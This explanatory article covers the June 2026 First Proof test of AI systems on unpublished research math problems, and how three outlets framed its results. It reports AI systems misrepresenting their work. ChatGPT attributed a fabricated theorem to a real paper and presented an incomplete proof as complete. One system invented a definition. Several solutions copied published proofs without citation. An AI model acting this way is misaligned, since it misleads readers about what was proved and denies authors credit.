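# Press framing of the June 2026 First Proof results as humans beating AI

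## What is First Proof, and how was its June 2026 test run?

First Proof is a project in which academic mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research that they have solved but not yet published. It has run three rounds, and First Proof (2026) reported the latest in October. Results of the second batch, released on 10 June 2026, showed that the best of four AI systems had solved six or seven of ten problems. Scientific American presented this as a school grade in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, while Husain (2026) presented it as a human victory in the Gulf News article *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), whose system came first, offered the same result in *ProofCouncil* as evidence that their system can handle real research problems. How fair each description is depends largely on what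 the test measured.

### Proofs, and the rest of mathematics

A proof is an argument that derives a new statement from definitions and established results, in steps that a competent reader can check. One wrong step makes the proof invalid, even if the statement is true. Contest questions often have numerical answers that a computer can mark, but an expert in the field has to read each research proof, because it runs to pages of prose and formulas, and two correct proofs of the same statement may look nothing alike.

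Proving is also only part of the job. In an interview that The Star ran as *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, divided research into three parts: looking for a big question worth asking, developing a framework that breaks it into smaller questions, and answering those questions and proving the answers correct. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), the project's founding paper, illustrates the point with the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. Grigori Perelman proved it, but only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a way of describing how such objects change.

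First Proof tests only the proving of small, well-defined statements, because that is the part of mathematical research its organizers know how to measure. Neither a perfect score nor a poor one would therefore have shown whether an AI system could find the questions or build the frameworks.

### Why unpublished problems?

Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text, including much of the mathematical literature, so a model that answers a published problem may have been trained on the solution. Researchers usually use "contamination" to mean that a model reproduces a solution rather than deriving it, as Adamczewski and Bloom put it in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They add that the boundary is blurry, since an answer that recombines known techniques can be good research. Testing is harder when a system can search the web, because the tester then has to separate skill at solving problems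 from skill at looking things up.

Other test-makers have tried to avoid this problem in other ways. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, keeps most of its questions private. But OpenAI paid for it and has access to some of the problems and solutions, as Abouzaid and colleagues pointed out. It is also limited to questions whose answer is a number or formula that a machine can check. LemmaBench and arXivMath take their questions from very recent papers, and *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) notes that the makers of both gave contamination as a reason.

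The First Proof organizers asked for problems that had come up naturally in a mathematician's work, that the mathematician had since solved, and whose solutions had never appeared in public. Every problem therefore already had a human proof, so none was an open problem.

### The February experiment

Eleven mathematicians posted the first ten problems on 5 February 2026. Most were lemmas, small results used as steps towards a larger theorem, and each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The organizers chose that limit because the AI systems were unreliable at greater length. They put encrypted answers online, gave anyone interested about a week to try the problems, and then released the solutions. The organizers, who said this was not yet a benchmark, asked participants for full transcripts but did not enforce any rules about human help or grade the answers.

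OpenAI and Google both posted attempts at all ten problems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared correct, as did six from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics system. Between them, they had solved perhaps eight problems at least partially. The best commercially available models had solved two in the organizers' own trials. Outsiders solved one more by combining such models so that they checked one another's work.

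Nobody could explain the gap between three and eight. The companies might have had better unreleased models, better software around them, or some help from people. Staff did help OpenAI's model. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), they sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier, asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI conceded that a properly controlled evaluation would have been cleaner. Google said that no human had intervened in its run, but the organizers could not verify this.

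Some problems were also contaminated. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that a proof nearly identical to that of the ninth problem already existed, and that an archived copy of one organizer's website contained a proof sketch for the first. The answers were very hard to check. OpenAI at first thought its proof of the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis.

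### What the organizers changed

Four of the eleven edited the second batch: Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin, and Williams. A nonprofit, the First Proof Foundation, now supported them. To address the two main problems from February, the organizers decided to run every AI system themselves and have experts formally grade every solution. They also raised the limit on the human proofs to eight pages, and took the ten problems from outside contributors after testing candidate problems on several current models.

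*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also sets out conditions for entry. An entry could call only models available to the public as of 28 May 2026, and it had to perform about as well as the best of those models. Its makers had to let First Proof publish its code, its logs and all of its output.

The organizers limited the test to public models because they wanted to tell mathematicians about tools that mathematicians could use. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organizers turned down offers to test internal models, which companies use themselves but have not released. Gilbert, a mathematician who wrote a problem for the project, explains in *First Proof, Second Proof* that they also wanted to know whether the public could use AI to solve the problems, and at what price.

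The rule shut out Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, and OpenAI was the only large company to take part. The June scores therefore describe what a well-funded outsider could buy in late May. They probably understate what the companies' best internal systems could do at the time, though the test could not measure by how much. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs informal AI tests, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see the internal models tried.

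### The four entrants

An entrant's base model is the language model that does the main reasoning. A harness is software that calls one or more models many times and has them check and correct the work. Three of the four entrants were harnesses from universities.

| System | Entrant | Team | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ProofCouncil (harness) | IMProofBench team, ETH Zurich and Aarhus | GPT-5.5 Pro |
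| B | UCLA Moonshot Harness | University of California, Los Angeles | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| C | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with no added harness | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| D | Momus (harness) | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Systems A, B and C shared a base model, so differences among them come mostly from the software around it. OpenAI's entry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, ran at the highest reasoning setting and received a single prompt for each problem, which asked for a complete and rigorous proof with careful citations. Even this entry was not quite a bare model, because it combines several models, as Scientific American explained.

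In the ProofCouncil harness, one instance of GPT-5.5 Pro, the "author", drafts a proof, and a second, the "critic", looks for gaps and errors. The author revises and the cycle repeats. When the author is stuck, it can send a question to a council of three models (Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and GPT-5.5 Pro again), which answer without seeing one another's replies. It can also hand calculations to a separate agent with algebra software. The software wipes the critic's record of the exchange every three rounds, because that record may bias the critic's verdict. A proof counts as finished only when the author marks it ready and a critic with no memory of the earlier drafts accepts it.

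### The run

First Proof ran the test from 28 May to 1 June. For each system, it started a fresh rented machine on Amazon's cloud service, copied over the code and the ten problems, and let the system run for up to 24 hours. Each system had one attempt, and nobody could prompt, correct or encourage it during the run. The systems could use the internet to call their models and fetch papers, but only First Proof's operator could access the machines from outside. First Proof did not limit computation, but each system had to log what it used.

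Abouzaid and colleagues rated the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed" under these conditions, compared with "not verified" for February. That seems right, and it is the clearest improvement on the first batch. People designed the harnesses and wrote their prompts beforehand, but without having seen the problems.

Errors from OpenAI's servers left ProofCouncil with no answer to Problem 6, so there were 39 solutions to grade instead of 40. The Princeton team also reported signs that timeouts had corrupted part of its run.

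### The grading

Thirty mathematicians served as referees, three for each problem, chosen from names that the problems' authors had suggested. They met at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications on 4 and 5 June. The editors had replaced the name of each AI system with that of an animal (Ocelot, Badger, Marmot), so that a referee could not tell whose work was on the table. Two or three referees read each solution. They gave the most weight to correctness and also commented on novelty, writing and citations. The editors then turned the reports into one verdict per solution, on a scale of four grades borrowed from mathematics journals:

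- Essentially flawless: any remaining disagreements are about style.
- Minor revisions: there are a few errors, which are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may be sound, but carrying it out properly would take significant work.
- Reject: there is no clear way to rescue the strategy.

First Proof counted either of the top two grades as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions determined whether a solution passed. When some referees asked where that line was, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician who knew the area repairing the error or gap. If the referee was confident enough in the repair not to need to see it, the grade was minor revisions. Otherwise it was major revisions. The editors added that a comprehensible and correct solution should receive at least minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

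ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, the problem's author, line by line in places without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected the same work from a human, but the mathematics was right and the solution passed. Its solution to Problem 8 depended on a claim that the cited papers did not support. The referees thought the claim was probably true, but proving it would have taken substantial work, so the solution failed.

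So the standard was lenient about scholarship but fairly strict about mathematics. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) described the second grade as "publishable with minor revisions", which is a little generous. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey with nine authors who also worked on the UCLA entry, says more carefully that the grade does not by itself make a solution ready to publish.

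### Who paid

The February experiment had no funding for its design or running, apart from a meeting that the Simons Institute in Berkeley hosted. The second batch needed substantial funding, mainly for the people who wrote and graded the problems. Grants came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund, which the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy runs with support from the trading firm XTX Markets. The Simons Institute and the Harvard center hosted meetings.

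First Proof also asked for donations from the companies whose systems it was considering testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both donated with no conditions attached, and a further donation from Google.org was pending in June. Anthropic did not enter a system, but OpenAI did, so one of the four entrants had helped fund the test.

That arrangement is awkward, but several safeguards limit the harm it could do. The company money went towards creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for each referee, and none of it paid the editors or the foundation's directors. Problem contributors promised not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. The referees did not know which solutions were OpenAI's, and First Proof published their reports alongside the solutions and the logs, so any mathematician who suspects a lenient grade can check the proof.

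## How well did the four AI systems do?

ProofCouncil passed six of the ten problems, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five each, and Princeton's Momus passed one. Seven problems had at least one passing solution. Abouzaid and colleagues published a decision on each solution, shortened here to one word. "Flawless" and "minor" are passes.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Princeton |
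|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Random heat equation | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
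| 8. Matroids and tropical geometry | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| Passes | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Of the 39 solutions, 5 were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, 3 needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. Nine of the rejections were Princeton's. The three systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro passed in 16 of 29 attempts.

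The figure of seven problems combines the results of all four systems. *From Solvers to Research* cautions that it is not a 70% score for any of them. ProofCouncil had no answer to Problem 6, and the other two GPT-based systems failed Problems 3 and 5. UCLA and ChatGPT passed the same five problems. Castelvecchi ranked UCLA second and OpenAI's ChatGPT third, but the decisions don't support that order. If anything, ChatGPT did slightly better, with two flawless solutions to UCLA's one.

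Each harness ran once, and a language model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a gap of one problem between two systems means little. The organizers had filtered the problems beforehand. In late April the contributors gave their candidate problems to GPT-5.5 at its high settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with 30 minutes for each attempt, and none of those models solved any of the ten that went into the benchmark. The screening left out GPT-5.5 Pro because it was not available on terms that kept the problems private. The organizers dropped two other candidates because the answer followed quickly from published work. The four systems would probably have scored higher on a random sample of lemmas from working mathematicians, since slightly weaker models had already failed on all ten of these problems.

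Princeton's single pass is the hardest score to interpret. The team reported that at least four calls to the model showed signs of a timeout or a clash between processes, and that "Disclaimer" statements from the controlling software had ended up in the output. Princeton's system, Momus, also used a different base model from the other three. Its low score could be due to the model, the controlling software or the faults, and we can't tell which from one run.

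### Six or seven?

Accounts of ProofCouncil's score differ by one, and they give different reasons. The main cause is that a run of server errors left ProofCouncil without an answer to Problem 6. UCLA and ChatGPT, on the same base model, both earned the top grade for that problem. ProofCouncil had done at least as well as ChatGPT on the other nine, so Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have earned "essentially flawless" there too. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry, according to their note on running times, but ProofCouncil's entry stayed blank.

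Scientific American instead attributed the range to some answers falling on the edge of the threshold for a pass. That is hard to reconcile with the published decisions on ProofCouncil. Its nearest misses were Problem 10, where both referees who gave a recommendation asked for major revisions, and Problem 8, where the disagreement was over major revisions or rejection. The editors record no dispute about whether any ProofCouncil solution should pass. The explanation fits a little better for ChatGPT, which the magazine scored at "four to five". ChatGPT's solution to Problem 2 had faulty references, and the referees considered marking it down but decided that the faults were easy to fix.

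The magazine also gave "six to seven" as the number of problems that at least one system had solved. That number is seven whether or not ProofCouncil is credited with Problem 6, because two other systems solved that problem.

First Proof's October release credited ProofCouncil with nine problems, two more than in the second batch, which implies a score of seven in June. (The same arithmetic gives OpenAI's model five, which matches the table.) Castelvecchi reported six for ProofCouncil, as did Schmitt and colleagues, who built the system and had the most to gain from the higher number. They left Problem 6 out of their analysis as uninformative. ProofCouncil earned six from nine answers, and seven is a reasonable guess at what it would have earned with working servers.

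### What did it take to pass?

Problem 7 was the only one that all four systems solved. Sucharit Sarkar of UCLA started from a string of letters and considered the ways to join them in pairs with curves. These drawings fit together into a geometric shape, and he asked whether that shape is always contractible, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point. The answer is no, and a single counterexample is enough to prove it. Sarkar and his coauthors had found theirs within hours.

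Every system found a counterexample, but the write-ups varied widely. ProofCouncil proved that its shape was, topologically, the surface of a sphere, which is more than the question required and is how most topologists would have argued. One referee called its solution the "closest facsimile" to a real mathematician's. UCLA's solution was far too long and relied throughout on the undefined term "admissible". The referees agreed that it fell below publication standard, but it passed because the arguments were correct.

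Problem 2 tested whether a system could recognize and adapt an existing proof. A Möbius band is a strip whose ends are joined after a half twist. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had proved that a paper strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide to form one without passing through itself. For First Proof he replaced the paper with a surface of triangles, each of which changes shape so that its edge along the boundary gets shorter and its other two edges get longer. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit. Schwartz chose this version so that a system could not simply quote his theorem, but would have to find its own proof or understand his well enough to adapt it.

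The three GPT-based systems all adapted Schwartz's argument for the lower limit, which depends on finding two line segments across the strip whose images in space are perpendicular, lie in one plane and do not touch. Princeton appealed directly to Schwartz's theorem, which he had tried to prevent, but the theorem does not apply to triangles that stretch. Schwartz had written beforehand that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed", but none of the systems produced one. He had also expected that a good graduate student who knew his paper could solve the problem fairly quickly. Still, the second half of the problem asks for bands that come as close to the limit as one likes, and ProofCouncil built them from six triangles in a way that surprised the referees.

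The most impressive solution of the round was to Problem 5, which concerns a random version of the heat equation. Heat spreads along a rod, noise disturbs the temperature at every point and moment, and an extra push acts only where the temperature is exactly zero. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti asked whether such a system can settle into more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. It cannot, but this is difficult to prove because a push concentrated at a single value is too irregular for the usual methods. Their proof compares how solutions behave over very long times.

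ProofCouncil found a different argument:

1. It used the stochastic sewing lemma, a tool developed by Khoa Lê, to bound the total effect of the push. The human authors had also used a lemma of this kind, but in another way.
2. With that bound, it could treat the push as a small disturbance of the ordinary random heat equation, whose equilibrium mathematicians already know.
3. It concluded that at any finite time the new system gives probability zero to every set of outcomes that has probability zero in the known equilibrium.
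4. A classical argument then shows that there is only one equilibrium.

The conclusion in the third step of ProofCouncil's proof holds at finite times, while the corresponding property in the human proof concerns the long-run limit. Abouzaid and colleagues therefore describe ProofCouncil's intermediate result as somewhat stronger. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless but wanted clearer writing.

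The harness may have mattered a lot, judging by the other attempts at Problem 5. ChatGPT, which had the same base model, presented its answer as a complete proof, but it cited a theorem that holds for almost every starting point as if it held for every one. This error hid the central difficulty, and the editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding it. UCLA listed several conditions that would each have been enough to complete a proof, and admitted that it had not established any of them.

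Problem 3, as worded, went beyond what its human authors could prove. It concerns coins that each land heads with probability *p* and have weights that add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of *p* for which the total weight of the heads is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zurich had a proof for values of *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that proving it for all values up to 1/3 might be as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which has been open for almost 40 years. Their main idea was to notice the problem's connection to that conjecture.

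ProofCouncil missed the connection. Instead it proved the inequality when *p* is 1 divided by a whole number, and when *p* is 2 divided by a whole number of at least 6, a family of cases that seems to be new. It also gave counterexamples for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees judged the mathematics correct and recommended minor revisions. UCLA and ChatGPT tried and failed to prove the inequality for the whole range up to 1/3. Both relied on lemmas that their cited sources do not contain. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas, and a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would imply another open conjecture. ProofCouncil therefore passed with a partial answer, and the human solution was also partial.

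Problem 9 asked for a way to interpret certain algebraic coefficients as counts of objects. Three systems gave correct answers that differed from each other and from the human one. Of the four submissions, the referees liked ProofCouncil's best, finding it simpler than the human version but more contrived. ChatGPT's passing answer to Problem 6 followed the same general strategy as the human authors but, in one referee's words, with the "conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

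### The three problems that nobody solved

The systems did worst on Problem 4, which Larry Guth of MIT contributed. It concerns maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that never increase the area of any surface. Guth proved how large the first box must be, compared with the second, for such a map to exist. His proof depends on an unusual idea, which is to study what the map does to the space left after removing a rectangle from the second box.

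ChatGPT's attempt is the clearest example of fabrication in the test. It gave a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it had to prove, attributed it to a numbered proposition in one of Guth's earlier papers, and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. That paper contains no such theorem. UCLA proved a weaker result that follows from standard facts. Princeton's attempt had two false inequalities on the first page. ProofCouncil's attempt went further than the published literature and contained some of Guth's ideas, though not the most novel one. ProofCouncil said plainly that it had not proved the result.

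On Problems 8 and 10, the better attempts had a workable strategy but lacked the hard technical steps. Problem 8 asks whether a certain symmetry of a matroid (an abstract structure that generalizes linear independence) extends to a larger family of geometric objects. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang of the University of Michigan had predicted that an advanced AI system would probably find the right construction, but put its chance of verifying it clearly and correctly at 40–50%. The attempts seem to have failed at roughly that verification step. ProofCouncil's depended on the unsupported claim described earlier, UCLA's had major gaps in two lemmas, and ChatGPT's offered only a vague paragraph about standard arguments for the crucial step.

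Problem 10 asked for a proof that certain algebras of operators, assembled according to a graph, have a property called proper proximality. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT had sensible plans but did not prove the central lemmas. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair ProofCouncil's attempt. UCLA did not answer the question, and Princeton invented a definition of proper proximality.

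Schmitt gave Castelvecchi much the same explanation. In some cases the systems lacked one unexpected idea, and in others they had the right overall structure for a proof but could not work out the details. Lauren Williams suggested to him that the unsolved problems were further from the existing literature. Her explanation fits Problem 4 better than Problem 10. The contributor of Problem 10 described the human proof as a counterpart of a published argument about groups, though a difficult one to carry out.

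In many of the failed proofs, the writing hid the gap. Referees often found routine steps worked out in meticulous detail, while the hardest step got a sentence or a bad citation. Nikhil Srivastava described this to Moskowitz as an unusual "texture". This pattern makes checking slow, because a reader has to get through pages of correct but unnecessary detail to find where the proof fails.

Other AI models are not yet a dependable substitute for that reader. Schmitt and colleagues examined how ProofCouncil's internal critic behaved on the nine problems. On Problem 10, the critic that remembered earlier drafts accepted the proof seven times, and a fresh critic correctly rejected it each time. But a critic accepted the faulty proof of Problem 8, and on Problem 3 the critic rejected every round of a solution that the referees later passed. The team later asked GPT-5.5 Pro to grade the Problem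 8 solution. It partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions, which would have been a passing grade. After seeing the human proof, it changed its grade to major revisions.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, report that Ansatz, a newer harness from UCLA, later passed all ten of the same problems. Nine of those passes are full solutions that the harness's own verifying model accepted, including those to Problems 4 and 10, and the tenth is a partial answer to Problem 3. No referees graded the answers, and the runs took place after First Proof had put the human solutions online. The team also tested a version of the harness in which the AI agents reviewed their own work. The agents rejected 3 of 831 submissions, while a fresh verifier rejected 20 of a selection of 206 that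 the agents had accepted. Ansatz may well have solved problems that no system solved in June, but its score of ten is not directly comparable with ProofCouncil's six.

### Missing credit

Referees found missing or wrong citations in at least 11 of the 17 passing solutions, including four of ProofCouncil's six and four of ChatGPT's five. The grading rules allowed solutions with these faults to pass.

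Problem 2 was the worst case. ProofCouncil borrowed from Schwartz without credit, including his labels for points (B, T, D and H). UCLA's solution used the same labels and cited two older papers on Möbius bands, but not Schwartz's. One referee, evidently Schwartz, found the omission "pretty shocking". ChatGPT cited him, but only as background to the half of the proof that drew less on his work. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a human who submitted work like this would have been accused of plagiarism.

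Problem 1, which asks for a mathematical structure whose symmetries are all computable in one sense but have no uniform definition in another, raised a similar issue. The UCLA and ChatGPT solutions used a technique closely resembling one of Dan Turetsky's and did not mention him. The referees could not tell whether the systems had drawn on his papers or arrived at the idea independently, though they thought the former reasonably likely.

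The systems had instructions to cite sources better than they did, and the harnesses also tried to check their citations. The citation failures matter because a mathematician who wants to use one of these proofs needs to know which parts are new and where to look up the rest.

### What did the answers cost?

| System | Total cost | Passes | Cost per pass | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | $3,186 | 6 | $531 | 22.9 hours |
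| UCLA | $4,799 | 5 | $960 | 23.1 hours |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $117 | 5 | $23 | 5.8 hours |
| Princeton | $1,014 | 1 | $1,014 | 7.8 hours |

The costs cover only the use of the models, not the development of a harness or the referees' time. The first three come from the companies' bills. Princeton's logs recorded only the amount of text processed, so First Proof estimated the cost from Google's list prices. The running times are not quite comparable, because the harnesses worked on the problems in parallel, while ChatGPT's figure is the sum of its times on nine of the ten problems.

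ChatGPT was by far the cheapest, at roughly $8 to $16 a problem. UCLA spent 41 times as much to pass the same five problems. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that an academic team can improve on its base model's mathematics, at substantial expense. In this round, the scores support that conclusion only for ProofCouncil, which passed two problems that ChatGPT alone did not, Problems 3 and 5.

ProofCouncil spent $215 on Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, which ChatGPT also solved, and $1,025 on the two other problems it solved. The remaining $1,945, about 61% of the total, went on the three problems it failed, including $951 on Problem 4 alone. Mohammed Abouzaid was presumably referring to Problem 4 when he told Scientific American that some runs had cost almost $1,000 and produced a wrong answer, although in this case ProofCouncil gave an answer that it described as incomplete. Schmitt and colleagues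 say that they did not try to make the system economical. They also found that it tended to get stuck repeatedly patching one flaw in a proof. A better rule for when to give up might have saved a good part of that money.

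## What did Scientific American, Nature and The Washington Post report?

All three outlets interviewed people who had taken part in the test and reported scores that differ by at most one problem, but they left readers with very different impressions. In their headlines, Scientific American gave AI a low grade, Nature said humans had outperformed it, and The Washington Post asked whether mathematics as a human endeavor was over. Some of these differences go back to the coverage of the February round.

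### The February coverage

The contest between humans and machines was in the headlines before First Proof had any results. The Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* appeared before the organizers released their solutions, when the only available scores came from the organizers' own trial, in which GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think had solved two of the ten problems. The Gazette also said that AI could not do the earlier parts of research, finding a good question and building a framework for it. That may well have been true, but First Proof would not test it.

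The organizers' aims encouraged this kind of story. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist who helped set the February problems, told the Gazette that the group wanted to push back on the idea that AI had "solved" mathematics by doing well at Olympiad problems. Reporters who explained that purpose faithfully could easily end up writing about AI falling short.

Scientific American published its first report once the solutions were out but before experts had vetted the AI systems' attempts. It called the results "mixed" in the headline, above a photograph of teenagers sitting an exam. It was less cautious in the opening line, writing that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians", but admitted a few lines later that it was too soon to say how many problems AI had solved without help.

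Scientific American reported a higher count when it returned to the February round some weeks later. It called the results "surprising" and said that AI had solved as many as eight problems at least partially. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in the first article that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models, and in the second that the performance was higher than he had expected. The two remarks are compatible because public models did solve only two or three problems, and the higher scores came from OpenAI's and Google's own systems.

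By April the tone of the coverage had changed. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described the same round as arguably the moment when AI models "finished graduate school". The tone changed partly because several of the companies' proofs had by then held up. But Quanta was also comparing the models with their own earlier performance, while the first Scientific American report had compared them with professional mathematicians.

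### Scientific American's "C–"

In June the reporters had finished grades to work from. Joseph Howlett's article for Scientific American came out on 10 June, the same day as the results. The "C–" appears only in its headline, and neither Howlett nor anyone he quoted explained it. First Proof graded individual solutions and did not give any system an overall mark.

Howlett himself concluded that language models are becoming useful but "deeply flawed" research assistants. He wrote that their best performance was still improving, and he credited them with finding obscure references and persistently trying familiar techniques in new settings. He also reported missing citations, expensive wrong answers and "copious amounts of garbage" that somebody has to sort through.

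The complaint about garbage fits February better than June. Litt spoke of thousands of pages of it after the first round. In June the rules limited each solution to 12 pages, so the 22 that failed should have totaled at most 264 pages. Even so, Williams told Howlett that grading AI solutions was "kind of a painful, thankless task".

Howlett's article omits the result most favorable to AI, ProofCouncil's new argument for Problem 5. The argument had impressed the referees, and Abouzaid and colleagues singled it out in the summary of their report. Howlett instead relayed Mohammed Abouzaid's account of a system that had carried out a strategy the people who wrote the problem had considered and found too tedious. The proof of Problem 5 would have made AI look inventive, rather than tireless as this story does.

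### Is seven out of ten a C–?

The United States has no national grading scale, but many schools and colleges give a C– for 70 to 72% and a D– for 60 to 62%. On such a scale, solving seven of the ten problems earns a C– and solving six earns a D–, while ChatGPT's five earn an F. The headline grade therefore requires either crediting ProofCouncil with the problem it lost to server errors, which raises its result by a whole letter, or combining the work of all four systems.

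The bigger problem with calling 70% a C– is that the score means little without knowing how hard the questions were. A teacher writes an exam about what the class has studied and expects a well-prepared student to answer most of it. First Proof's organizers wanted problems that a standard approach would not solve, and none of the models they tried in April had solved any of the final ten. The 70% is more like a slightly stronger class's score on an exam made up only of questions that everyone in another class got wrong.

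Even on ordinary exams, a low percentage can be an excellent result. The Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, has 12 questions worth 10 points each. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), only five students in the previous year's contest scored 80 or more, or two-thirds of the points, and fewer than 1% of entrants got at least half.

The Putnam is also much closer to a school exam than First Proof is. Noam Elkies of Harvard told the Gazette that contest problems are guaranteed to be solvable within an hour or so under closed-book conditions. Research problems have no such guarantee. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, who contributed Problem 6, told the organizers that the work behind it took them four to five months of serious effort. Two of the AI systems each solved it in a run of at most 24 hours.

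A letter grade is too lenient in one respect. ProofCouncil got a pass on Problem 2 after copying the structure and labels of a published proof without credit, and a teacher who noticed a student doing that might well give the answer no marks. On the other hand, a school exam would have given partial credit for the sound strategies in some failed solutions. It's hard to say what the total would be after all these adjustments, but the difficulty of the problems matters most, and it makes "C–" much too harsh as a description of ability.

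In Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?*, Howlett distinguished homework problems, which have answers a teacher can check and grade, from research, in which mathematicians try to prove whether statements are true or false. The headline also described the test as AI's "hardest math test yet", so an attentive reader would know not to take the grade at face value. The C– is at least a fair warning about reliability, since anyone who had trusted ChatGPT's answers to these ten problems would have been wrong on half of them.

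### Nature's comparison with humans

Nature's headline of 12 June made the stronger claim that "Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test". The line below it described AI systems as falling short of "top human expertise". Castelvecchi gave no human score for comparison in the article. He supported the claim by saying that the contributors had already solved their own problems. First Proof required that of every contributor, so it would have been true even if the AI systems had solved nine problems.

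None of the four people he quoted compared the systems' ability with that of mathematicians. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team came closest, saying the systems had sometimes missed a critical idea in the human proof. Williams thought it was unclear whether the unsolved problems were harder than the others.

Castelvecchi also wrote that ten researchers had each provided a question. Abouzaid and colleagues name 17 contributors, because several problems were joint work. The difference matters a little because the headline is about human ability, and the "humans" in it were specialists working on questions from their own research, often in teams. Jonathan Mattingly, one of the three contributors of Problem 5, wrote that solving it had required "the right mix of people", some who had the idea for the proof and others who knew how to establish the estimates it needed.

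The article is more careful than its headline. Castelvecchi referred in his opening paragraph to "the AI models that took part", and later named systems that the rules had excluded, including some of the strongest. He also noted that an OpenAI model had solved an 80-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May. Beside the text, Nature linked to its own story about that result, and described researchers as "astonished" in that story's headline.

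First Proof's decisions do not support Castelvecchi's ranking of UCLA above OpenAI. His ranking matches the order of the systems in the organizers' report and may have been taken from it. Abouzaid and colleagues labeled the systems A to D in the order in which each team's participation became definite.

If that is what happened, the slip was small, but it misleads readers about harnesses. The ranking suggests that UCLA's added software improved on plain ChatGPT, although both passed the same five problems.

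### The Washington Post's question

The Washington Post published Carolyn Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor. Does AI mean it's over?* on 14 June. Johnson (2026) began with 30 mathematicians gathering at Harvard to grade AI answers to a problem set, and reported that seven of the ten problems had received "a passing grade" across the four systems.

Johnson's larger subject was the future of mathematics as a profession, and First Proof was one of several developments she covered from what she called a "head-spinning month" for the field. She also described the Erdős result and the Leiden Declaration, a manifesto with more than 2,300 signatories that proposes guidelines for the ethical and transparent use of AI in mathematics.

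The people she interviewed mostly answered no to the headline's question. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who was also the contact for the company's First Proof entry, said that the models lacked a broader agenda of their own. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University and a coauthor of the declaration, expected the job to change but not disappear. Williams objected to the idea that mathematicians only pull conjectures out of a box and try to prove them.

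A test of ten short proofs could not have settled the question. The Post's and Nature's headlines both wrongly extend a result about small, well-defined statements to people and machines in mathematics generally, although the Post at least phrased its claim as a question. One headline points towards AI's triumph and the other towards its defeat.

Johnson described the good solutions more fully than the other two reporters. Only she mentioned that a system had found a different strategy from the human one and impressed the referees. She also quoted a statement in which First Proof's editors described both "genuine capability" and "systematic weaknesses".

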